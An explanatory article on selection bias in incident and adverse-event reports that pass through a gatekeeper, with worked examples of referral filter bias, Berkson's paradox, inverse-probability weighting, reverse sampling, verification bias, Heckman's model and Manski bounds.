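# Selection bias in incident and adverse-event reports that pass through a gatekeeper

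## How a gatekeeper changes what a sample shows

Selection bias is a systematic error in an estimate that arises because some cases were more likely than others to enter the data. Records of accidents, side effects and other failures are prone to it because the people who study them rarely observe the events themselves. A family doctor decides which patients a specialist will examine. A hospital's safety office decides which mishaps go to the regulator, a drug manufacturer decides which complaints count as reportable reactions, and an AI company decides which logs of a misbehaving system an outside investigator may read. The reviewer's count and grading of the cases both depend on what the gatekeeper chose to pass on.

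A gatekeeper is a person, organisation or automated filter that decides which cases go on to a reviewer. Passing a case on is a referral (also called a report, escalation or disclosure, depending on the field), and the referral probability is the chance that a case of a given kind gets through. Reviewers mostly want to know prevalence, the share of a defined population (patients, admissions, runs of an AI agent) in which the event occurs, and severity, how much harm a case did or could have done, on a stated scale. A sampling frame is the list from which someone draws a sample, and cases missing from the list can't be selected. If a reviewer draws files at random from a gatekeeper's referrals, the sample therefore represents the referrals rather than the whole population.

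Victims and witnesses also filter cases before any gatekeeper sees them. A patient may stay at home, or a nurse may decide that a near miss isn't worth reporting. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) treats these decisions separately from referral, with entries for volunteers, people who don't respond, patients attracted by a famous clinic, and illnesses that people under-report out of shame. It cites a postal survey of American veterans in which 85% of non-smokers, but only 67% of cigarette smokers, replied within 30 days. If the group surveyed were half smokers and half non-smokers, smokers would make up 44% of those early replies.

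The arithmetic of the distortion is the same whether a gatekeeper or a volunteer does the choosing, but the prospects for correcting it differ. *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity* (Bethlehem, 2012), a paper from the Dutch statistics office, notes that a correction would be possible if we fully knew how people decide to take part in a survey, but that nobody does. For a gatekeeper, that knowledge may at least exist, in a written policy or in the code of a filter. A gatekeeper also tends to keep the cases it doesn't send, whereas people who never come forward leave no such record. But a gatekeeper often has an interest in what the reviewer concludes.

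### Ten thousand events

Suppose that 10,000 events occur in a year, 100 of them severe and 9,900 mild. The gatekeeper refers half of the severe events and 1% of the mild ones, so the reviewer receives 50 severe cases and 99 mild ones. This is reasonable if the reviewer has little time and the severe cases matter most. The last column below shows the result for a gatekeeper who instead favors mild events, referring 1% of the severe events and 2% of the mild ones.

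| | All events | Referred, severe favoured | Referred, mild favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Mild | 9,900 | 99 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 149 | 199 |
| Severe share | 1% | 34% | 0.5% |

The first gatekeeper makes the problem look far rarer and more severe than it is. The reviewer's count of events is 67 times too low. If the events arose among a million hospital admissions, the true prevalence is 1%, but the reviewer computes about 0.015%. Meanwhile, the severe share appears to be 34% instead of 1%. If a severe event leads to ten lost days of work and a mild one leads to one, the true average is 1.09 days, but the referred cases average 4.02. The count of severe events is the most accurate figure, at 50 against a true 100, because the gatekeeper referred half of them.

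The second gatekeeper might be an organisation that is accountable for its own failures and prefers to refer the routine ones. The reviewer now gets more cases than before, 199, but learns much less about serious harm. The share of severe events in the sample is half the true share, and it is based on a single case. If each severe event has an independent 1% chance of referral, the reviewer would see no severe events in more than one year out of three.

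A gatekeeper who refers 1.49% of all cases, regardless of severity, would also send about 149. On average, those cases would have the right mix of severity, with one or two severe cases among them, but their count would still understate prevalence by a factor of 67.

The pattern in the first gatekeeper's file has had a name in medicine since 1979, when Sackett listed "referral filter bias". He defined it as the possible increase in the concentration of rare causes, multiple diagnoses and "hopeless cases" as sick people move from primary to secondary to tertiary care. His example was secondary hypertension, high blood pressure caused by another disease, at the Cleveland Clinic. *Referral filter bias*, a modern entry in the online Catalog of Bias, repeats the definition with little change and adds that its editors know of no formal evaluation of the bias. The term covers only filters that concentrate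 bad cases in the sample, so it excludes the opposite bias, which arises when a gatekeeper holds bad cases back.

### The covariance formula

One formula covers all three gatekeepers:

> mean severity among referred cases = true mean severity + (covariance of severity and referral probability ÷ mean referral probability)

Bethlehem gives the formula for surveys in which some people don't answer. An earlier paper, *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009), gives the same formula for samples in which people choose whether to take part. The derivation has two steps. First, the referred average weights each case by its referral probability, because a case with a probability of 0.5 is fifty times as likely to be referred as a case with a probability of 0.01. This average is the sum of each event's severity times its referral probability, divided by the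 sum of the probabilities. Second, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so dividing by the mean referral probability gives the formula. Bethlehem writes it as an approximation because the number of cases that arrive varies by chance, but the error is small once referrals are reasonably numerous.

True mean severity is the average over all events, including those nobody referred. The covariance is the average, over all events, of (severity minus mean severity) times (referral probability minus mean referral probability). It is positive when more severe events are more likely to be referred, negative when milder ones are, and zero when severity and referral probability have no linear relation. The mean referral probability is the expected coverage of the reviewer's dataset, meaning the share of all events the reviewer can expect to receive. Because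 the covariance is divided by this probability, a small covariance biases the reviewer's average severity more when few events are referred.

If a severe event is scored as 1 and a mild one as 0, the invented numbers fit the formula. The true mean is 0.01. For the gatekeeper who favours severe events, the mean referral probability is 0.0149 and the covariance is 0.00485. Dividing the covariance by the mean probability gives 0.326, and adding the true mean gives the 34% in the table. For the gatekeeper who favours mild events, the mean probability is 0.0199 and the covariance is about −0.0001, which lowers the result by half a percentage point to 0.5%.

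Bethlehem splits the covariance into a correlation and two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean). The bias is zero if the correlation is zero or if every case has the same referral probability. Otherwise it tends to grow as the mean probability falls, and Bethlehem calculates the maximum bias for each mean probability. With a response rate of 60%, a survey's average can be off by at most 0.8 standard deviations of the variable being measured. He contrasts this with a 2006 Dutch web survey that 170,000 of some 12.8 million adults completed. The average participation probability was 0.0133, which raises the maximum bias to 8.6 standard deviations. The gatekeeper who sends 149 events out of 10,000 has a similar average referral probability, 0.0149, so the maximum bias is similarly large.

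A large sample does not protect against this bias. In the example, the true severe share is 1%, but a standard 95% confidence interval calculated from the 149 referred cases runs from 26% to 41%. With a hundred times as many events, a million in all, there would be 14,900 referrals and the interval would narrow to between 33% and 34%. *The law of large populations* states that, for a given correlation between being on record and the value recorded, the bias grows relative to the ordinary standard error with the square root of the population. At the coverage in the example, a correlation of only 0.005 would raise the observed severe share from 1% to 1.4%.

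In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng applied this reasoning to survey data on the 2016 American presidential election. He found that the self-reported votes carried about as much information as a simple random sample of 400 people, a loss of 99.98% of the nominal sample size. On average, actual results lay further from the usual confidence interval in states with more voters. He summarized this as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In a smaller comparison, Bethlehem set three Dutch web-panel polls against the 2006 election result. They missed by an average of 1.27 to 2.00 seats per party, even after weighting, while a probability sample of 2,600 people missed by 0.36. The probability survey also used face-to-face interviews, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap.

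Some events have a referral probability of zero, usually because they never entered the log from which the gatekeeper chooses. Schonlau et al. (2009) treat such gaps in the sampling frame as a separate kind of error from non-response, and Bethlehem gives a separate formula for the bias they cause. The bias equals the share of the population outside the frame, times the difference between the average inside and the average outside. Suppose the log, which is the frame here, holds 8,000 of 10,000 events and 60 of the 100 severe ones. The severe share is then 0.75% inside the log and 2% outside it. The bias is one fifth of that difference, or a quarter of a percentage point, so even a complete copy of the log would show a severe share of 0.75% when the true share is 1%.

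### Several gates, and gates that move

Cases often pass through more than one stage of selection. *Symptoms and selection bias* (1989) divides the selection of patients on their way to a specialist into three stages: the patient's decision to see a doctor, the general practitioner's diagnosis and treatment, and the referral. The probability that a case passes every stage is the product of its probabilities of passing each one, given that it passed the earlier ones.

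When reports pass through several gates in a row, a moderate preference for severe cases at each gate multiplies into an extreme one overall. If each of three gates passes 80% of the severe cases that reach it and 20% of the mild ones, 51.2% of the severe cases and 0.8% of the mild ones get through all three. The fourfold preference at each gate has become a 64-fold preference overall. Applied to the 10,000 events, this chain would deliver about 51 severe cases and 79 mild ones, a severe share of 39%. Asking each gatekeeper whether they filter heavily would not reveal the problem, because each could truthfully say no.

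Two gatekeepers can also introduce strong biases that cancel out. Suppose the first gatekeeper sends on the same 50 severe and 99 mild cases as before, and a legal department then withholds 49 of the severe ones. The reviewer receives 1 severe case in 100, which happens to be the true proportion, so comparing the final file's severe share with the truth would not reveal either bias. If the legal department withheld fewer severe cases the next year, that share would become less accurate.

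More generally, a change in the gatekeeper's threshold looks like a change in the events themselves. If the 10,000 events stay the same but the gatekeeper who favours severe cases starts to refer 2% of the mild events instead of 1%, the reviewer's total rises by two thirds, from 149 to 248, and the severe share falls from 34% to 20%. Anyone plotting these figures would report that incidents are becoming more frequent and less serious, and could plausibly attribute this to more users and better safeguards. If the gatekeeper instead refers only 0.5% of the same mild events, the total falls by a third and the severe share rises to 50%.

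The number of severe referrals stayed at 50 throughout. To infer from this that only the threshold moved, a reviewer must assume that the gatekeeper treated severe events the same way in both years, and that assumption is in doubt.

Thresholds change for ordinary reasons. Sackett lists changes in definitions and diagnoses over time among the reasons that earlier patients can't be fairly compared with later ones. He also notes that the same illness can have different labels in different places, such as "bronchitis" in Britain and "emphysema" in North America. He describes popularity bias as well, in which interest in a condition influences whom a clinic admits. Newspaper coverage of an incident could similarly lead staff in a safety office to send on cases they would have closed a month earlier, so that the count jumps while the public is watching it.

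### Unrelated traits that become related

Besides distorting counts and averages, a gatekeeper can create an association between two unrelated traits. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, gave the classic demonstration in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), using diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder as his example. Some doctors at the time thought the two were connected, and surgeons were removing gallbladders to treat diabetes.

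In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey works through a simplified example. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have gallbladder disease, independently of each other. A person with only one condition has a 5% chance of appearing in the hospital sample, and a person with neither has a 1% chance. Someone with both has two separate 5% chances, which combine to 9.75%.

| | Gallbladder disease | No gallbladder disease | Share with gallbladder disease |
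|---|---|---|---|
| Population, diabetic | 300 | 9,700 | 3.0% |
| Population, not diabetic | 29,700 | 960,300 | 3.0% |
| Hospital, diabetic | 29 | 485 | 5.7% |
| Hospital, not diabetic | 1,485 | 9,603 | 13.4% |

Among hospital patients, gallbladder disease appears less than half as common in diabetics as in everyone else. This is because patients without diabetes had to be admitted for some other reason, and for many of them that reason was gallbladder disease. A doctor who overlooked this might conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder.

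The admission probabilities alone determine the size of the effect. The association between two conditions can be measured with an odds ratio, which is the odds of one condition among people who have the other divided by the odds among people who don't. A ratio of 1 means no association. Selection multiplies the true odds ratio by a factor equal to the admission chance of people with both conditions times that of people with neither, divided by the product of the chances for people with only one. Here the factor is (0.0975 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.39. If people with both conditions had been much more likely to enter hospital, the factor would have exceeded 1 and the two diseases would have seemed positively associated.

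For a long time this effect was only a theoretical argument. *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy and a guide to a history* (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014) describes lively debates about it, and Sackett quotes a 1974 review that said nobody had established its practical importance. He and his collaborators then looked for the effect in household interviews with a random sample of 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. The odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement was 1.06 in the whole sample and 4.06 among those who had been in hospital. Between fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, it fell from 1.89 to 0.37. The exact sizes are unreliable, since only five hospital patients had both conditions in the first comparison and only one in the second. But the distortion went in opposite directions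 for two pairs of ordinary complaints in the same survey, so a reviewer can't assume that hospital data exaggerate associations.

Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a later, starker example, in which two analyses of the link between malaria and salmonella infection in children used different control groups. Malaria seemed protective when the controls were uninfected children (odds ratio 0.4), but seemed to be a risk factor when the controls had another bacterial infection (odds ratio 1.9).

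A filter can bias a sample without anyone intending it or making a decision. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a dispute over autopsy records in which arteriosclerosis and cancer seemed to exclude each other. Two critics built a numerical example in which the diseases were unrelated in the population, and differing risks of death alone produced the pattern among the dead.

The same mistake can happen with incident files. If a hospital refers only mishaps that injured a patient or involved a device failure, every referred mishap in which the devices worked must have involved an injury. Some of the referred device failures harmed no one. The referral policy alone therefore makes injuries more common in the file where the equipment worked, but a reviewer who sees this pattern might start to wonder whether faulty devices make staff more careful.

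### Why the referred cases cannot settle the matter

A reviewer who knows all this might hope to work backwards from the file to the truth. The file in the main example has two numbers in it, 50 severe cases and 99 mild. Behind each one stand two unknowns, how many such events occurred and what fraction of them the gatekeeper referred, and the file records only their product. Very different worlds produce the same file:

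| Severe events | Referred | Mild events | Referred | True severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 9,900 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 100% | 99 | 100% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 1% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 198 | 50% | 96% |

The gatekeeper withheld nothing in the second row and almost every severe event in the last, where nearly all events are severe. Every row predicts 50 severe and 99 mild referrals, so no analysis of the severity grades can favour one row over another. More data wouldn't help, because another year under the same rule would add roughly 50 severe and 99 mild referrals, which would fit all four rows equally well. Closer reading of the files can turn up hints. For instance, if no case falls below a certain grade, the gatekeeper probably applied a cut-off at that grade, but this doesn't show how many events fell below it.

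The usual theory of sampling avoids this problem by assuming that every member of the population has a known selection probability greater than zero. Bethlehem, summarizing Horvitz and Thompson's classic 1952 result, writes that unbiased estimates are always available under this condition. A gatekeeper typically makes the selection probabilities unknown, and incidents missing from the log have no chance of being selected.

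Estimating the severe share requires information from outside the file. The total number of events, 10,000, would correct the count but not determine the severe share. The referral rule, under which half of severe events and one in a hundred mild events are passed on, would give both. Dividing 50 by 1/2 and 99 by 1/100 yields the original 100 severe and 9,900 mild events. A random sample of the cases held back could reveal the rule, which is why weights and reverse sampling can correct some of the bias. These corrections need additional data, a difficulty Berkson recognized in 1946. In the passage that Sackett quotes, he could find no ready way to correct hospital figures without acquiring "data which would themselves answer the primary question".

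## Correcting the sample with weights, reverse sampling and bounds

Berkson's pessimism about correcting selection bias is justified when a reviewer has only the reports that the gatekeeper passed on. A reviewer who also knows the referral rule can correct the count by weighting each case by one divided by its probability of referral. If the rule is unknown, a sample of a few hundred withheld records can be used instead. A reviewer with neither the rule nor the records has to model the gatekeeper's behaviour or report the full range of answers that the data allow.

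### Inverse-probability weights

When a mild event with a 1% chance of referral arrives, it represents 100 mild events: itself and, on average, 99 others that the gatekeeper kept. A severe event with a 50% chance represents two. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general method for samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. Statisticians now call it inverse-probability weighting:

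> estimated total = sum, over the referred cases, of (value of the case ÷ its referral probability)

An event with referral probability *p* adds its value divided by *p* to the sum if it reaches the reviewer, and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore *p* times the value divided by *p*, which is the value. The expected contributions of all events, referred or not, add up to the true total. This holds however severity and referral are related, even if the gatekeeper strongly favours severe cases.

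If every event has a value of 1, the sum recovers the 10,000 events. The weights also correct averages. If the value is the number of working days lost (ten for a severe event, one for a mild one), the sum is 1,000 + 9,900 = 10,900 days, which gives the true average of 1.09 per event rather than the 4.02 in the file. The multipliers that epidemiologists apply to reported stomach infections work the same way.

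The figures are exact because the invented gatekeeper referred exactly the expected number of cases. If chance decided each referral, the number of mild referrals would typically be off by about 10. Each has a weight of 100, so the estimated total would be off by about 1,000. Mansournia and Altman, in *Inverse probability weighting*, note that weighting a deliberately unbalanced sample tends to make estimates less precise. They also advise against the ordinary 95% confidence interval, which may contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

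Errors in the assumed referral probabilities distort the estimates more than random noise does. If the reviewer assumes that the gatekeeper refers 2% of mild events when it actually refers 1%, the estimated number of mild events falls to 4,950 and the severe share doubles to 2%. If the reviewer assumes 0.5%, the estimate rises to 19,800 and the severe share halves. The same half-point error in the referral probability for severe events, 49.5% instead of 50%, would change their estimated number only from 100 to 101. The weights are most sensitive to error where referral is rarest and the reviewer sees the smallest share of events.

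A written policy is a risky source for these probabilities. If the policy requires staff to refer every severe event but they refer only 50 of 100, a reviewer who trusts it will give severe cases a weight of 1 and report only 50.

Referral probabilities that are correct on average can also produce misleading results. Suppose that half of the 100 severe events involved a faulty device, and that the gatekeeper refers 80% of those and 20% of the others. The reviewer receives 40 device cases and 10 others. The overall probability is 50%, as before, so doubling every case gives the correct total of 100. But the weighted count of device cases is 80, when the true number is 50. The weights have to reflect every trait that influences referral and is related to what the reviewer wants to measure.

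Weighting fails completely for cases that have no chance of referral. Suppose 20 of the severe events are in litigation and the lawyers never release them, while the other 80 each have a 50% chance of referral. About 40 arrive, and the reviewer doubles them to 80, but the litigated 20 are still missing because the file contains no litigated case to weight. *Constructing inverse probability weights for marginal structural models* lists positivity, the requirement that no class of case has a zero chance, among the method's four assumptions. Very small chances are a milder problem, since they leave the estimate right on average but nearly useless in any given year. Ten events with a referral probability of 0.1% each would usually produce no referrals, and about one year in a hundred they would produce a single case that counts as 1,000.

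The designers of a survey set the probabilities, so they are known. In other data, analysts have to estimate them, usually with a regression that predicts who drops out. Mansournia and Altman call this use more controversial because it depends on a correct model that includes every relevant variable, "which cannot be assured". One of their examples is a breast cancer trial in which 619 women assigned to tamoxifen switched to a rival drug, letrozole, after early results favoured it. The plain analysis gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.87 in favour of letrozole. The ratio fell to 0.79 when the analysis left out the switchers' later follow-up and weighted the remaining women to represent them. Whether 0.79 is closer to the truth depends on whether the model captured the reasons that women switched. The regression also requires records of the people who dropped out, so a reviewer would need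 some information about the cases that the gatekeeper held back.

### Families found through an affected child

Geneticists found a situation in which the referral probability cancels out. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive gene, each child has a one-in-four risk of the condition. A researcher who wants to confirm the one-in-four figure can't recognise carrier couples whose children are all healthy, so families enter the study only through an affected child. Among sixteen two-child families, the expected numbers are:

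| Affected children | Families | In the study? | Children in the study | Affected children in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | No | 0 | 0 |
| One | 6 | Yes | 12 | 6 |
| Two | 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 7 families | 14 | 8 |

Eight of the 14 children in the study are affected, or 57%, although the risk is 25%. The distortion is smaller in larger families because fewer of them have no affected children. With ten children per family, the figure would be 26.5%.

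Wilhelm Weinberg, a Stuttgart doctor, published corrections for this in 1912, as Stern recounts in *Weinberg, Wilhelm*. R. A. Fisher took up the same problem in 1934. A proband is an affected person through whom the researchers found the family, and Weinberg's proband method counts only each proband's siblings. The six families with one affected child each have one proband, whose sibling is healthy. In the remaining family both children are probands, and each has one affected sibling. That makes 2 affected siblings out of 8, or 25%.

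The method still works if doctors refer only some of the affected children. Suppose each affected child independently has a probability *p* of becoming a proband. On average, the six families then supply 6*p* probands with healthy siblings, and the last family supplies 2*p* probands with affected siblings. The corrected share is 2*p* out of 8*p*, or 25% for any *p*. The uncorrected share gets worse as *p* falls, approaching 62.5% when *p* is very small, because a family with two affected children has two chances to enter the study.

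A proband's affected siblings are found whether or not a doctor referred them, so the proportion of them who are probands in their own right also gives an estimate of the referral probability, *p*. *Epidemiology of Rare Hereditary Diseases in the European Part of Russia* applied Weinberg's method to a regional survey that had aimed to find every affected person. The corrected ratios matched the expected 0.25 for recessive conditions and 0.5 for dominant ones, and the estimated probability of registration was 83% in the recessive families and 72% in the dominant ones.

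All this depends on each affected child coming forward independently of the others. Motulsky, in *Formal Genetics of Humans*, gives reasons to doubt it. Parents are more likely to bring a second child to hospital if doctors treated the first one successfully. In a German study of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the geneticist Becker found that parents generally didn't bring in younger brothers after doctors had failed to help the first affected boy. If parents never present a second child, the sixteen families yield seven probands, only one of whom has an affected sibling, and the method gives 14% instead of 25%. Greenberg (1986), in *The effect of proband designation on segregation analysis*, adds that researchers often don't know exactly how their families were found.

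Motulsky also describes a bias in samples of families collected from published articles. These samples include too many families with a striking number of affected children, because doctors were more likely to write them up. He considers a sound statistical correction impossible because doctors' preference for interesting cases does not bias the sample in a simple, reproducible direction.

The proband method works because siblings in the families it studies all face the same known kind of risk, so a proband's siblings are representative of children at risk in general. Incident files rarely have this structure. For example, other events on the same hospital ward in the same week as a severe one may well be worse than the hospital's average event.

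### Sampling the cases held back

A more direct solution is to examine what the gatekeeper held back. Reverse sampling does this by drawing a random sample from all cases, or from those held back, and tracing which ones reached the reviewer. In the 10,000-event example, it could work as follows.

1. The gatekeeper gives the reviewer a list of all 10,000 logged events. One line per event is enough, provided each has an identifier.
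2. The reviewer crosses off the 149 events already on file, which leaves 9,851.
3. The reviewer draws 500 of these at random, and the gatekeeper hands over the full records of those 500.
4. Graders score the new cases on the same scale as the old ones. Ideally they see both sets shuffled together and don't know which cases the gatekeeper had referred.
5. The reviewer scales up the result. Each sampled case represents 9,851 ÷ 500 = 19.7 cases held back.

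Suppose the graders find 3 severe events among the 500. The estimated number held back is 3 × 19.7 = 59, and adding the 50 already on file gives 109, close to the true 100. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on three cases, for which a standard 95% interval on the expected count runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Multiplying by 19.7 and adding 50 gives a range of roughly 62 to 223 severe events.

This range is wide, but the file alone was compatible with anything from 50 severe events to nearly 10,000. The sample also gives the referral rates. If there were 109 severe events, the gatekeeper referred 46% of them (range 22% to 81%), compared with 1.0% of mild events. The reviewer can use these rates to weight next year's file, as long as the gatekeeper's threshold hasn't changed. With a larger sample of 2,000 cases, 10 of them severe, the range for the total number of severe events would narrow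 to between 74 and 141.

Finding no severe events in a random sample of 500 rejected cases does not show that the gatekeeper refers most of the severe events. The 95% upper limit on the expected number in such a sample is about 3, so up to about 59 severe events could still be among the rejected cases. In the example there are 50, and a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about 7% of the time.

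The reviewer can often get a more precise estimate by sampling suspicious rejects more heavily. Suppose that 200 of the 9,851 rejects look suspicious, perhaps because the log entry mentions an injury or a manager overruled a junior employee who wanted to refer the case, and that these 200 contain 40 of the 50 severe events held back. The reviewer checks all 200 and uses the other 300 draws on the remaining 9,651 cases, so each draw represents 32 cases. Those 300 most likely contain no severe event. The total is then at least 90 (50 on file and 40 found), with an upper limit of about 187, compared with 62 to 223 before. Over many repetitions, the standard error of the estimate would fall from about 30 events to about 18.

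The remaining 300 draws are still necessary, but a single severe case among them would raise the estimate by 32 and the upper limit to about 269. If the suspicions were baseless and the 200 contained only their proportionate share of severe events, the standard error would rise to about 39. The estimate would still be right on average, because every rejected case had a known chance of selection.

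That last condition is why the reviewer should draw the sample. If the gatekeeper offers 500 "representative" rejects, that is purposive selection, which Neyman (1934) compared with random sampling, and the gatekeeper will have filtered the reviewer's sample too. The stopping rule also matters. Suppose the reviewer decides to open files until the third severe one appears, and it is the 500th file. The obvious estimate, 3 in 500, is too high on average because the search ended on a severe file. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that the unbiased estimate is found by subtracting one from each number. Here that gives 2 in 499, which implies 39 severe events held back instead of 59.

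"Reverse sampling" has no settled meaning in statistics, and it is different from Haldane's "inverse sampling". The nearest established term is two-phase sampling, in which researchers apply a cheap measurement to everyone and an expensive one to a subsample. Mansournia and Altman describe a two-phase mental health study. Patients filled in a short screening questionnaire, and the researchers then gave a definitive diagnostic test to a subsample that deliberately included a large proportion of those who had screened positive. Weighting by the known selection probabilities recovered the prevalence among all patients.

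Reverse sampling uses the gatekeeper's triage as the questionnaire. The reviewer examines every referred case and 500 of the 9,851 others, so the selection probabilities are 100% for a referred case and 5.1% for any other. The estimate of 109 is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate, with weights of 1 and 19.7 respectively. It doesn't use the gatekeeper's own referral probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether the gatekeeper was careful, erratic or dishonest in choosing what to refer, as long as the list is complete and the records are genuine.

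A reviewer can instead draw the 500 from all 10,000 events and check which of them are in the referred file. This gives less information about severe events, since the sample would include only about five and the reviewer already holds half of them. But it works when the referred cases have lost their identifiers, and it can show at which of several gates a case stopped. Message tracing applies the idea to transcripts by having an investigator pick messages from the original log and look for them in the copy.

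Neither version finds events that nobody logged. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists, can sometimes account for such events, but it needs a second list produced by a different process.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers ran into the problem of unexamined rejects when they tried to measure the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Only a more invasive procedure, such as a biopsy, shows who really has the disease, and a scan or blood test acts as a filter because doctors mostly biopsy patients whose result was abnormal. If they biopsy nobody else, every confirmed case is one the test caught, so the test appears to miss none. This is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

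In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, which suggests a sensitivity (the share of diseased people whom the test flags) of 91%. The Begg-Greenes correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Since 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans probably did too. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. The correction also raises the specificity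 (the share of healthy people whom the test clears) from 58% to 91%.

A gatekeeper's sensitivity is the probability that a severe event is referred. A reviewer with only the 149 referred cases can see that 99 of them were mild and may complain about false alarms. The reviewer can't calculate the miss rate, because the file leaves out the 50 severe events that the gatekeeper held back. A company has the same problem when it tests an automated filter by checking only the items the filter flagged.

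The correction needs some rejects that were checked, and these must be typical of all rejects. The 40 patients who had biopsies after normal scans may have had them because of worrying symptoms. Their cancer rate would then be higher than that of the other 360 patients with normal scans, and the correction would overstate how many cancers the scan misses. A random sample of rejects avoids this problem, which is a reason to prefer reverse sampling to a gatekeeper's ad hoc spot checks.

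Even then, the result can depend on one or two patients. Cronin and Vickers vary the number of cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% with five cancers, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. They found the same problem in published research. A 2004 study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 122 verified patients out of 435 and no observed misses. One miss would have cut the figure to 70%. A study of heart scans with 32 observed misses gave a much more stable estimate. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

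Cronin and Vickers also ran simulations with 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had their diagnosis verified. They measured accuracy as the chance that a diseased patient scores higher on the test than a healthy one, and set the true value at 0.75. The correction was nearly unbiased over 2,000 runs, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 fully verified patients would have been about as precise. Precision depends on the number of rejects checked, and above all on the number of misses found among them, but hardly at all on the size of the whole programme.

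Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias but their authors hadn't recognised it. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

### Heckman's selection model

A reviewer who can't open any of the withheld records may still know something about them, such as the date, the department and the type of equipment. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a way to use such information. He applied it to women's labour supply, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. For incidents, the model has two equations:

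> severity = a prediction from the recorded traits + *u*
>
> the gatekeeper refers the case if: a score from the recorded traits + *v* is greater than zero

Here *u* stands for everything unrecorded that makes an event more severe, and *v* for everything unrecorded that makes the gatekeeper more likely to refer it. If the gatekeeper reads the full account and reacts to alarming details that the recorded traits don't capture, *u* and *v* tend to be high together. Their correlation, ρ (rho), measures the hidden selection. If *u* and *v* follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve), then:

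> mean severity among referred cases = predicted severity + ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of *u*. The last term, λ, is the inverse Mills ratio, which depends only on the referral probability and grows as that probability falls. It is 0.80 when the gatekeeper refers half of all cases and 2.53 when it refers 1.49%, as in the main example.

The Stata software manual describes two ways to fit the model. Maximum likelihood estimates both equations jointly, while Heckman's two-step estimator is simpler. In the two-step method, the analyst first uses all cases, referred or not, to estimate how the recorded traits affect the chance of referral, and computes λ for each case. The analyst then regresses severity on the traits and λ among the referred cases. The coefficient on λ estimates ρ times σ, and dropping the λ term from the fitted equation gives predicted severity for all events.

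The second step works well only if some variable affects referral without affecting severity. Economists call such a variable an exclusion restriction. Suppose the safety office is short-staffed in some weeks and refers fewer cases. If the average severity of referrals rises in those weeks, the office is evidently holding back milder cases, and the size of the rise shows how strongly it selects for severity. Staffing would not be a valid exclusion restriction if a shortage across the hospital also caused worse accidents, and the referred cases can't show whether it did.

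Without a valid exclusion, the answer comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution, as Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021) point out. One approach they describe is to fix ρ at several plausible values, instead of estimating it, and see how the result changes. Suppose the gatekeeper refers 1.49% of cases, the referred cases average 60 on a 100-point severity scale, and σ is 10 points. With no recorded traits, a ρ of 0.1 implies a true average of 57.5, a ρ of 0.3 implies 52.4, and a ρ of 0.5 implies 47.4. If a reviewer has no basis for choosing among these values, the true average could be about 13 points lower than the average in the file. If the gatekeeper prefers to hide severe cases, ρ is negative and the true average is higher than 60.

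### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski calculates bounds without assuming anything about the unseen cases. In the example, the reviewer knows of 50 severe events and 99 mild ones. Suppose the gatekeeper has also disclosed the total, 10,000. If all 9,851 unseen events were mild, the severe share would be 0.5%. If all of them were severe, it would be 99%. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) shows that the data alone can't narrow this interval. Its width always equals the share of cases the reviewer hasn't seen, here 98.5%.

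The same reasoning gives bounds on an average, provided the scale has a lowest and a highest value. If every event leads to between one and ten lost working days, the average lies between 1.045 and 9.91 days. The true average is 1.09 days, near the lower bound. Without a maximum, there would be no upper bound, because a single unseen catastrophe could raise the average by any amount.

Bounds this wide are still useful for testing other people's claims. A reviewer who reports that 34% of events are severe has assumed that the unseen events resemble the seen ones. Manski points out that data can't refute such an assumption, since it concerns only the missing cases. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions. He recommends adding assumptions one at a time to see what each contributes.

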